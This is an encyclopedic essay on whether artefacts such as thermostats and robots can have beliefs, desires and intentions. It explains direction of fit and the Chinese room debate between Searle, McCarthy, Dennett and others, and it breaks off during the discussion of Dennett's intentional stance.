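# Intentionality in artefacts: can devices have beliefs, desires and intentions?

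## Aboutness, direction of fit and simple devices

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, the property of being about something or directed at something. Thoughts and words have this property, as when a belief that the earth moves is about the earth, but most things, such as pebbles, lack it. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether artefacts such as thermostats, robots and computers running programs can have intentional states, and so whether it could ever be literally true that a machine "believes" or "wants" something. The best-known denial comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that nobody could create intentionality just by designing programs, and that any mechanism capable of producing it would need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

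Much of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from work on human language and action, and it helps to know the terms before considering machines.

### Aboutness and intending

Intentionality means being about or directed at something, not doing things on purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *intentio*, "directed at", and most of its examples involve no deliberate action. A belief that the weather is rainy today is about today's weather. A desire for a mosquito to buzz off is directed at the mosquito and its possible departure. Regrets and memories are about the past. All of these are intentional states, meaning states with intentionality.

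Intending is narrower than aboutness. A person who intends to write a book review is settled on doing so, and can be settled before taking a single step towards it, like the reviewer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) who has yet to open the book. The intention is about writing the review, so it is an intentional state, as is the belief about the rain, but that belief is not an intention. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, follows Searle in capitalising the broader sense, and holds that everything intentional in the sense that applies to actions is also "Intentional", but not the reverse.

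One might deny that a machine ever intends anything, or make the much stronger claim that none of its states is about anything.

### The shopper and the detective

In her book *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man going round a town with a shopping list. The list expresses an intention if he wrote it himself, or works as an order if his wife gave it to him. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. By the end of the trip, the two lists may contain the same words.

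Suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to tell his wife that he can correct it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". But if the detective's record has "butter" on it when the shopper bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should cross out the word.

The shopper's list and the detective's list can contain the same words, and the basket can hold the same goods in both cases. The lists differ in which side is at fault when list and basket don't match, which philosophers call a difference in direction of fit. The detective's words should match the world, whereas the shopping list is there for the world, in this case the shopper's purchases, to match. Anscombe used the comparison to understand the knowledge people have of what they are intentionally doing.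 The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes it in those terms, with the shopping list standing for practical thought and the detective's list for "speculative" thought, and notes that the difference is now called "direction of fit".

The phrase "direction of fit" came from another Oxford philosopher, J. L. Austin, who used it for a different distinction. Austin (1953), in *How to Talk*, described a toy world in which every item belongs to exactly one type, and a toy language whose only sentences have the form "I is a T", such as "1227 is a rhombus". Even in this language, a speaker can use the same sentence to do different jobs. Someone asked to identify a specimen has to find a name to fit the item, whereas someone asked to pick out the daphnia on a microscope slide has to find an item to fit the name. Austin compared the difference to that between fitting a nut with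 a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. Both jobs are ways of asserting that something is the case, so Austin's distinction does not separate assertions from orders, or beliefs from desires.

Searle combined Austin's phrase "direction of fit" with Anscombe's lists in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, which sorts the things people do in speaking, such as stating, promising and ordering. He separated the content of an utterance from its force, so that a statement, a request and a promise could share the same content, and he used direction of fit as one of the main differences between forces. Statements and descriptions have the same direction of fit as the detective's list, while requests, commands, vows and promises have that of the shopper's. He also matched each kind of speech to a state of mind that it expresses, even when the speaker is insincere. Stating something expresses a belief,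 promising expresses an intention, and ordering expresses a desire.

That pairing made it natural to apply direction of fit to the states of mind themselves, as Searle did in his 1983 book *Intentionality*. Belief and perception have the mind-to-world direction of fit: the state should match the world. Desire and intention have the world-to-mind direction: the world should come to match the state. (The names are easy to get backwards. Whichever comes first in the name is the side that has to do the fitting.)

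This distinction relies heavily on the words "fault" and "should", and there are rival views about what to replace them with. Kissine points out, for example, that if it stays dry tomorrow, a desire for rain is unsatisfied and a belief that it will rain is false, both because of how the world turned out, so saying that the world is at fault in one case is not enough to distinguish the two.

### One door, three states of mind

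Searle's other term is "conditions of satisfaction", which means whatever must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled or an intention to be carried out. A state has these conditions whether or not they are met. A false belief about the weather is still about the weather, and it is false because the weather does not meet its conditions.

Take the content "the door is shut" and a woman upstairs in bed thinking about her front door.

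Someone might believe that a door is shut. The belief's condition of satisfaction is that the door is shut. If the door is open, her belief is false, and she ought to change the belief to fit the facts. Going downstairs and shutting the door would make "the door is shut" true from then on, but she would still have been wrong a minute earlier.

She might instead want the door to be shut. The condition of satisfaction is still that the door is shut, but the direction of fit is reversed. If the door is open, her desire is unfulfilled but not false, and learning that the door is open gives her no reason to stop wanting it shut. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of University of Western Ontario course notes on Searle's theory, offers a test for the mind-to-world direction, which is whether it makes sense to call the state true or false.

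An intention has a slightly different kind of content from a belief or a desire. A person can believe that a door is shut or want it to be shut, but she intends to shut it or to see to it that somebody does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who report an intention that something be so can usually recast it as an intention to bring it about, although some philosophers deny that intentions are restricted to actions in this way.

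Intentions also have a stricter condition for success than desires. Suppose a draught slams the door while she is feeling for her slippers. She has what she wanted, because how the door came to be shut makes no difference to her desire. But she has not carried out her intention, because she did not shut the door. Similarly, Kissine points out that if I intend to lift my arm, it is not enough for somebody else to haul it up with a rope and pulley. On Searle's analysis, an intention is part of its own conditions of satisfaction, so hers is satisfied only if she shuts the door and that very intention causes her to shut it.

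Desire and intention also differ in commitment, which matters more for choosing between plans. The woman may want the door shut more than she wants anything else and still lie there weighing that against the cold stairs, without having decided to shut it. She can want it shut for warmth and open for the cat without being confused, but she would be confused if she intended both to shut it and to leave it open. Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, built a theory of intention around this commitment. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argued that people are planning creatures who settle in advance on what to do, and that the resulting plans guide their later conduct and coordinate it over time in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not.

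Bratman's most telling case is a tie, in which a person settles on one of several conflicting options that are equally attractive given everything the person wants and believes. The person's desires and beliefs favoured none of the options beforehand, but after settling the person is going to take one of them. Settling seems to have added something, and Bratman concluded that intentions are distinct states of mind that do not reduce to clusters of desires and beliefs. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Even on that view a desire alone is not an intention, so the modest claim that intending is more than wanting holds on either account.

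Direction of fit is different from direction of causation, though the two are easy to confuse when discussing machines. When the woman sees that the door is open, causation runs from the world to her mind, because the open door causes her experience. The fit is mind-to-world, because her experience has to match the world. When she carries out an intention, causation runs from her mind to the door, and the fit is world-to-mind. The University of Western Ontario notes describe perception and action as mirror images for this reason. A causal connection therefore does not establish a direction of fit. Sunlight causes a curtain to fade, but nobody would say that a curtain that failed to fade was mistaken about the sun.

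### How a thermostat works

The standard example of a simple device in these debates is the thermostat, which is worth describing first in purely physical terms.

An old-fashioned wall thermostat contains a strip of two metals, say brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends one way as the room heats up and back the other way as the room cools. This is the sensor, a part whose state changes with some feature of the surroundings. Near the tip of the strip is an electrical contact. When the room gets cold enough the strip touches the contact, a circuit closes, and the current switches on a heater. The heater is the actuator, the part that changes the surroundings. (Strictly the thermostat is only the box on the wall, but the example is of little interest without the heater.)

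The dial fixes the set point, the temperature that the controller works to bring about. In a mechanical thermostat, turning the dial to 20°C moves the strip or the contact so that the two meet at a different temperature, and no number exists inside the box. The gap between the strip and the contact varies with the difference between the room's temperature and the set point. The "comparison" is just the gap being open or closed, and no separate part carries it out.

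An electronic thermostat pulls these roles apart. Its sensor is usually a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A chip turns the resistance into a number *T*, and subtracts *T* from a stored number *s*, the set point, to get the error *e* = *s* − *T*. A typical rule might be:

- if *e* is 0.5°C or more, switch the heater on;
- if *e* is −0.5°C or less, switch it off;
- otherwise leave the heater as it is.

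With the thermostat set to 20°C, the heater comes on when the room falls to 19.5°C and goes off when it reaches 20.5°C. Without this gap, the heater would switch on and off continually. The room temperature therefore drifts up and down around 20°C, often going slightly beyond these limits because a radiator stays hot for a while after the boiler stops.

Feedback makes the arrangement a controller. The heater warms the air, and the warmer air alters the sensor, which eventually turns the heater off. If somebody opens a window, the same loop compensates, within the limits of the heater's power, although nothing in the device detects whether a window is open. The thermostat has a sensor and an actuator, with a fixed rule connecting them. A thermometer has no actuator, and a heater on a clock timer has no temperature sensor, so it will go on heating a room that is already too hot.

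People treat a thermostat's sensor reading much like the detective's record in Anscombe's example. If it shows 20°C in a freezing room, the engineer corrects the reading and leaves the room alone. The set point is more like the shopping list, because when the dial is at 20°C and the room is at 15°C, the heater comes on and the dial stays where it is. These similarities in how people repair and use the device may not be enough to give its states conditions of satisfaction, which leaves open whether a thermostat, or some much more complicated machine, can really have states with either direction of fit.

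Even if a machine had states of both kinds, it would not necessarily be able to choose between plans. Selecting a plan means comparing represented courses of action and adopting one because of how it compares. A person in a cold room might consider running the boiler or closing the window, and decide to close the window because it is cheaper. A thermostat makes no such comparison, since it has only a reading, a set point and a rule that turns the heater on when the difference between them is large enough.

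## Searle's case against intentional states in devices

Searle denied that anything could have intentional states solely because it runs the right program. He called the opposing view "strong AI". On that view, a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states, and its program explains how people do the same. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. He also counted people as thinking machines, and accepted that a man-made machine could think too if its makers duplicated whatever in the brain produces thought.

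Searle's argument about programs does not rule out intentional states in every device. An old-fashioned thermostat with a bimetallic strip runs no program, so the argument cannot show that it lacks beliefs. A robot does run a program, but perhaps its body makes a difference. Searle thought that neither thermostats nor programmed robots have intentional states, but he needed a further argument for each.

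### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said that the machine literally understood the story.

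Searle imagined doing the computer's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols between batches and handing certain symbols back. The rules are "formal", meaning that they identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. With practice he answers as well as a native speaker. He also receives stories and questions in English, and to an outsider his answers in the two languages are equally good, although he understands only the English.

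The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* boils this down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese would make any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

This is an argument about understanding a language, and it takes something more general to reach beliefs and desires. In 1984 Searle offered a short form with three premises:

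1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form alone does not amount to content and does not suffice for it.

He concluded that no program is enough, by itself, for a mind.

The second premise involves direction of fit. Searle pointed out in 1980 that the belief that it is raining is defined by its content, which has conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit. People can express that belief in sentences of many different shapes, so no particular shape is essential to it. A program, however, consists only of shapes and operations on them.

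The thought experiment supports the third premise, and Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, attacked that support. They imagined somebody waving a magnet in a room, seeing no light, and concluding that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is much too low to see. Similarly, a man's shuffling of symbols might amount to understanding even though it doesn't look like it. The comparison shows that such intuitions can mislead. But physicists had a worked-out theory of how waves amount to light, and the Churchlands could not point to a comparable theory of how symbol-shuffling amounts to understanding. They did not even believe that it does, since they thought the brain works differently.

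The first premise, that programs are formal, is also open to question. A program printed on paper is purely formal, but a computer running it is a physical object with causes and effects. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers made this point with a parody, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which argues that following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. Searle had already offered an answer. The same program could run on water pipes, or on a computer made from pebbles and a roll of toilet paper, and he thought it obvious that neither would understand anything. In his view, if a particular machine can do more than these can, that is not because of its program. A defender of strong AI has to say that the pipes would understand, provided they went through all the right steps. Many people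 find that incredible, but their disbelief is a weak argument against it.

### Whether the whole system understands

The most common objection to the Chinese room, known as the "systems reply", is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and leave the room to work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him. He still would not understand Chinese, so the system would not understand it either.

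This answer moves from "he does not understand" to "nothing in him understands", which does not follow. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, parts of our brains solve the equations needed for catching a cricket ball, although most people who can catch could not solve them. If part of a person can do what the person cannot, then something in the man's head might understand Chinese even though he does not.

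Searle anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that they are not remotely alike. He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is about whether they mean something to a subject other than the man.

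David Cole, another philosopher, extended the story to illustrate that possibility. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but the argument is supposed to apply to any program, including one that could keep up an ordinary conversation. In Cole's version, people outside ask in Chinese how tall you are and what you had for breakfast. Searle's own height, breakfast, memories and opinions play no part in producing the answers. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, someone other than Searle has it, and so Searle's failure to understand proves nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could create an understanding that does not affect at all the consciousness of the person carrying it out.

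Cole's conclusion is only conditional, and Searle fairly objected to the argument people give for going further. The only reason anyone offers for thinking that the system understands is that it produces the right answers, and his example was designed to cast doubt on that reason. So Searle's response fails to prove that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but it is more successful as a warning that right answers alone don't show understanding.

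### A camera and a pair of arms

The next proposal, known as the "robot reply", was to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Its program would control the body so that the robot did something very like seeing, walking about and hammering nails. Defenders of this reply agree that the original computer understood nothing, but they think the robot would understand.

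The robot matters more than the other variations for the question of beliefs, desires and intentions, because its camera and motors correspond to the two directions of fit. In the room, what happens to the symbols doesn't depend on whether there is a hamburger anywhere in the world. A sensor such as a camera could give the machine states that are supposed to match its surroundings, and actuators such as motors could let it have states that its surroundings come to match. A robot with a camera pointed at an open door and an arm that can push the door shut seems to have the equipment for believing that the door is open and for intending to shut it.

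Searle replied that anyone who appeals to the robot's camera and arm has already given up strong AI, because they admit that thinking requires causal relations with the outside world as well as operations on symbols. This is correct, but it does little to weaken the case that robots can have beliefs. A device could have beliefs even if its program alone were not enough to produce them.

Searle therefore needed to show that the robot has no intentional states either, so he imagined himself inside it. He still follows his rule book, but without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output reaches him as digits on a ticker tape.

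Suppose the robot is facing the open door. The man inside reads a string of digits off the tape and looks it up. He has not seen a door and has no belief about one, so if a faulty camera sends the digits for a shut door, he will look those up without being wrong about anything. His rules then tell him to hand out a certain symbol, and an arm outside pushes the door shut. He intended to hand out the symbol, but he did not intend to shut a door or move an arm, since for all he knows there is no arm. The camera has therefore given him no state with the mind-to-world direction of fit towards the door, and the motors have given him none with the world-to-mind direction. Searle concluded that the robot has no intentional states at all and is "simply moving about" because of its wiring and its program.

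Part of this is surely right. Adding a camera and an arm to a computer is not enough to give its digits a direction of fit, because, as with the faded curtain, a causal connection is not sufficient. A cable from the camera to the computer ensures that the door affects the digits, but it does not by itself determine when the digits would be mistaken.

But Searle draws his conclusion about the robot from evidence about the man inside it. When a woman shuts her front door, a nerve cell in her spine helps move her arm. The cell doesn't intend to shut the door, but nobody infers from this that she doesn't. The Churchlands made the same point about language, noting that no single neuron understands English. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that people see and understand, not their brains. On her view, Searle plays the part of the robot's brain, and in that role he is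 the wrong kind of thing to have the robot's understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two cases that distinguish Searle from the robot. If asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might reply that it sees an old friend, while Searle, asked the same thing in English, would complain about seeing the same four walls. And if the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty, because he would not know about it. These cases are good evidence that Searle is not the one who sees or acts, but poor evidence that the robot is, because a runaway lorry, which has no intentions, can also wreck a street without its driver's knowledge.

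Searle claimed that the man and robot together have no intentional states, for the reasons he had given earlier, mainly that the man could memorise the whole system. This is much less convincing for a robot, because the man can't memorise a camera or motors. If these stay outside him, his failure to understand no longer means that the whole system fails to understand. If he uses his own eyes and hands instead, he will probably start to learn what the symbols mean. The philosopher Tim Crane argued that if Searle had memorised the rules and then gone out among Chinese speakers, he would soon have worked out what the symbols meant. Defenders of the robot reply expect contact with the world to have roughly this effect.

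Many of them also held a theory of meaning that makes the man's ignorance irrelevant. On "externalist" causal theories, a state inside a system gets its content from its connections with things outside. Roughly, a system has a concept of kiwis if it uses a state to represent the presence of kiwis and that state has a suitable causal connection with their presence. The state might be in a brain, a computer or even a hydraulic machine. Neither the system nor anyone else needs to know about the connection. If some theory of this kind is true, the digits on the tape could be about the door even though the man reading them has never heard of it.

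Jerry Fodor, who did much to develop the idea that thinking is computation, replied to Searle along these lines in 1980. He agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he accused Searle of fallaciously inferring that no connection between a robot and the world would be adequate because one, through a little man with a rule book, was not. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. He later distanced himself from this reply and argued that Searle in the room is not really running the program, because if he were, each symbol would directly cause the next step, with no man in between. Searle called this later argument perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor's earlier point seems better, but without an account of the right connections, it shows only that the question about robots is still open.

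Even a successful causal theory would not explain the difference between beliefs and desires. A causal link with kiwis could explain why a belief that there is a kiwi in the garden and a wish that there were one are both about kiwis, but not why the belief should match the garden and the wish should change it. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, looked for an explanation in the way a control system such as a thermostat uses its states.

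Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, and indeed irresistible, to suppose that it had intentional states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would drop the idea on learning that a formal program was responsible for its behaviour. By contrast, he said, we ascribe beliefs to dogs and apes partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. But knowing how a thing works is not in general a reason to deny that it has beliefs, since a complete neuroscience would not show that dogs have none. It is a reason only if the workings are of the wrong kind, and whether a robot's are was already the question at issue in the robot reply.

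### The thermostat with three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", thought that people could properly credit much simpler devices with beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps somebody to understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. These conditions are not always met together. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward when we know exactly how a machine works, as with a thermostat, but it is most useful when we know very little about how the machine works.

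McCarthy also sketched a way of checking such ascriptions. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. The sentence is in a language that we choose for our own convenience, and the machine need not contain any sentences. A further predicate, β(*W*, *M*, *B*), means that *B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. McCarthy's criteria for a good notion, which he admitted were vague, include these:

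- the machine's beliefs include enough of the obvious consequences of its other beliefs;
- they change in a reasonable way, through inference, observation or messages from outside;
- they are as consistent as possible;
- given its goals, the machine does what it believes will achieve them;
- if it makes assertions, it believes them, unless there is reason to think it is lying;
- if a smaller set of beliefs accounts for everything the machine does, we should prefer the smaller set.

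McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It also lacks the concept of being too cold, because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

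He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs and goals to thermostats to understand them, and said he was insisting on it partly as a provocation. He did see a modest benefit, because thermostats measure temperature in different ways while the three beliefs and the goal stay the same across designs. He also described a heating fault that made the upstairs of his own house too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve.

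In a passage from one of his later books, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave the same three as in the paper, with "just right" in place of "OK". The anecdote omits the goal, the only one of the four states with the world-to-mind direction of fit. Somewhat oddly, McCarthy treated goals as a special sort of belief, of the form "It would be good if...". By this definition, a goal differs from other beliefs only in its content, but in his scheme the real difference is that the machine acts to bring its goals about.

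Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a thermostat, the "hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs. Its beliefs would need direction of fit, propositional content (something that could be true or false, such as that the room is cold) and conditions of satisfaction. It would also have to be possible for them to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat was not a candidate for having beliefs.

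Searle wrote that his paper was not the place to argue against McCarthy, and so "I will simply assert the following without argument". He asserted that the study of the mind begins with such facts as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false. Searle may start there, since every theory has to start from something, but he gives no reason to anyone who, like McCarthy, does not accept that starting point. His Chinese room argument does not supply one, because it involves a person following a program, and a thermostat's bimetallic strip has no program to follow.

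Some of Searle's requirements are also more convincing than others. A thermostat cannot be superstitious, but it isn't obvious why a thing must be capable of superstition to have any beliefs. McCarthy had refused in advance to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he thought that present machines had "rather varied little minds". Direction of fit, content and conditions of satisfaction are harder to dismiss, because a state without them would not be about anything. McCarthy's scheme provides something for each. The sentence "The room is too cold" gives the belief its content, the belief is satisfied if the room is too cold, and it is false if the thermometer is faulty. However, McCarthy supplied both the sentence and the standard by which the faulty thermostat counts as wrong, so Searle could fairly ask whether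 anything about the thermostat itself makes it wrong.

He also argued that if McCarthy were right, the mind would be everywhere. Strong AI was supposed to explain what sets minds apart from thermostats and livers, and it could hardly do so if thermostats had beliefs too. He had used a similar argument against the systems reply, writing that his stomach processes information at some level of description, but nobody wants to say that it understands anything.

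As an objection to McCarthy, this is overstated. Searle quoted a sentence about most machines capable of solving problems, but when he drew out its consequences, he applied "most" to the other machines in the room, including the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy's criteria are much narrower. They exclude stones, because we can explain everything a stone does without ascribing beliefs to it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy also remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, and that the same may be true of a computer's bare hardware. Even if a thermostat had a few beliefs, we could still explain what is special about people, because the thermostat would differ greatly from them. It does not reason, has no beliefs about beliefs and lacks the concept of cold.

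Searle's more serious, underlying worry was that unless the line between the mental and the non-mental is "intrinsic to the systems", anybody could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. McCarthy's criteria do stop people from ascribing whatever mental states they like, but they are criteria for judging an observer's description, and Searle wanted to know what would make that description true.

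### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle argued that tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally speak of a thermostat as if it shared our states of mind. We say that a door knows when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, but nobody means that it knows this in the way a person knows something.

He later turned this into a three-way division, which Jafarov (2019) sets out in *Intentionality and Perception* using Searle's examples. If I say I am thirsty after a day without drinking, I am reporting a desire that I really have, and its intentionality is *intrinsic*. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" is also literally about being thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. If I say my lawn is thirsty, I am saying figuratively that it needs water. Searle called this *as-if* intentionality, but he did not regard it as a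 kind of intentionality.

On this scheme, the "20" on a thermostat's dial has derived intentionality, because people use it to stand for a temperature. Saying that the thermostat *thinks* the room is cold attributes only as-if intentionality to it. Searle could also attribute both directions of fit to the owner, who wants a warm room and an accurate reading, and so corrects the reading but not the set point. This would explain why the sensor reading seems like the detective's list and the set point like the shopping list.

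The division also answers critics who pointed out that the symbols in the Chinese room have meaning because they are Chinese. Searle agreed that they mean something to Chinese speakers, but that meaning is derived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that he held that observers who give a thing meaning in this way always rely on their own intrinsic intentionality. For the same reason, he thought that a computer that prints "4" when somebody types "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means four.

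In the 1990s he extended this idea to computation. He argued that nothing is a computer in itself, because an observer can find some computational interpretation for anything, even the molecules in a painted wall. His critics replied that a wall does not behave in the right way when conditions change. The chip in an electronic thermostat would have got a different result from its subtraction if the room had been warmer, but a pattern that somebody happens to pick out in a wall would not have changed to match. This seems a good reply, and it gives the chip an internal organisation that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. It leaves open whether that organisation is *about* the room.

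The difference between thirsty people and thirsty lawns does not show that devices are like lawns. Searle explains why people might speak of a thermostat's beliefs even if it had none, but his explanation cannot show that it has none, because a thing can serve our purposes and still have states of its own. Shepherds breed and train sheepdogs for their own purposes, for example, but the dogs still have their own beliefs about where the sheep have gone.

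Searle argued that giving up the division leads to absurdity. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or carrying out a project. If as-if intentionality were real intentionality, everything in the universe would be mental. Jafarov thinks this argument is unfair to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the contrast between intrinsic and derived intentionality but had his own way of avoiding the absurd result. At most, the argument shows that we need to draw a line between things that have mental states and things that don't, and robots might fall on either side of it.

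### Consciousness and the powers of the brain

Searle's later work makes the requirement for intrinsic intentionality much stricter. According to Jafarov, he took consciousness to be the mark of the mental, so a mental state must be either conscious or able to become conscious. A sleeping man's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris counts as mental because he could become conscious of it. The fatty sheaths around his nerve fibres could never be a conscious state, so Searle classed them as "nonconscious", even though the man's thinking depends on them.

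If Searle was right, a robot's inner state can be a belief or an intention only if it is conscious or could become so. Better sensors, finer motors and a more elaborate way of choosing between plans would not give the robot beliefs or intentions unless they also made it capable of consciousness. This requirement also helps explain why he kept asking what the man in the Chinese room was aware of, and why he was not persuaded by causal theories, which allow a state to be about kiwis even if nobody is aware of anything.

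The Chinese room gives little support to Searle's requirement that belief be tied to consciousness. The man in the room is fully conscious but doesn't understand Chinese. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone who doesn't accept Searle's link could hold that running a program creates understanding without consciousness. They could also hold that an advanced robot might have a dog's level of consciousness, with beliefs and desires to match, but understand no language. Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that consciousness had been the real issue all along. If so, the case against beliefs in devices is only as strong as the case for tying belief to consciousness, which needs its own argument.

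There is also some reason to doubt the tie between understanding and conscious experience. Suppose I ask you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you promptly reply 12. As you heard the question, however, you had the conscious experience of being asked for the sum of 10 and 14, although everything else in you worked as it should for 5 and 7. It is at least tempting to say that you understood the question and that the stray experience had nothing to do with your understanding. Searle would presumably have said that the case is impossible, or that you did not really understand.

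Searle's earlier claim about causal powers is more modest. To his three premises he added a fourth, that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else capable of causing a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He described this as a trivial consequence of the premise, and it does not imply that only a brain could cause a mind. An artificial heart must match a natural heart's power to pump blood, but it need not contain muscle. Similarly, an artefact would need the brain's power to produce intentional states, whatever that power turns out to be, but could lack the brain's other properties.

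Searle thought it obvious that a machine could think if engineers could build it a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with artificial neurons and all the rest. He allowed that something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, might think too. He compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll, which is a matter for experiment. He ruled out only the possibility that programming alone could produce thought. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce understanding.

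The weakness here is that Searle never identified the brain's special powers. Boden complained that insofar as we understand the brain, we understand it by looking at how it handles information, and a machine might handle information in the same way. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their inputs exactly as the old cells did. You would go on talking just as you do now, but if the chips lacked the special powers, at some stage you would stop meaning anything by your words. Pylyshyn thought this absurd. Searle could reply that the chips might have the right powers, since he had left that to experiment. But it is hard to see what experiment could settle this, because by hypothesis you would sound the same either way.

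## Whether a device's meaning is only borrowed from its makers

Someone can doubt Searle's claims about consciousness and the brain and still agree with him that any meaning in a thermostat comes from the people who make and use it. The argument for that view goes like this:

1. A device's states mean something only because designers or users give them a meaning.
2. A meaning that somebody else gives to a state is not the device's own.
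3. So the device has no intentional states of its own.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use an encyclopedia to show the appeal of the view that a device's meaning is borrowed from its makers. The book contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for looking things up. If somebody put the text into a computer with a program that answers typed questions, it would still be a reference book with a quicker index, even though a naive user might think a person was replying. A chess computer goes a little further, with states that stand for positions on the board and something like the goal of winning. But people made it as a toy to play against, so its goal and its board positions still seem borrowed from them. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but not really an argument.

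They have a point. Finding a human purpose behind one artefact after another shows that human purposes are enough to give a state a meaning, but no number of such examples establishes the first premise, that nothing else could.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what "own" means. Money that a woman inherits is her own, and so are the beliefs she picked up from her teachers. But if everyone agreed tomorrow that the "20" on thermostat dials stood for thirty, it would mean thirty, without a change in any thermostat. A teacher cannot change a former pupil's beliefs this way. The premise is therefore plausible for meanings that other people can change whenever they like, but not for meanings that merely started with other people.

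### Dennett's coin-testing machine

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between original and derived intentionality. His account of belief starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which Jafarov sets out. Someone taking the "physical stance" works from the thing's physical state and the laws of physics. Someone taking the "design stance" relies on what the thing is for, as when a man expects his washing machine to stop after forty minutes because he set it to. Someone taking the "intentional stance" treats the thing as a rational agent and expects it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. A chess player can predict a computer's next move fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen, though hardly anybody could predict the move from the computer's circuits.

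Dennett thought that a thing has beliefs if the intentional stance is needed to predict it. This let him avoid Searle's absurd result that everything in the universe is mental. The physical stance is enough to explain why a lectern doesn't move, so there is no reason to credit it with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and a belief that it is already there.

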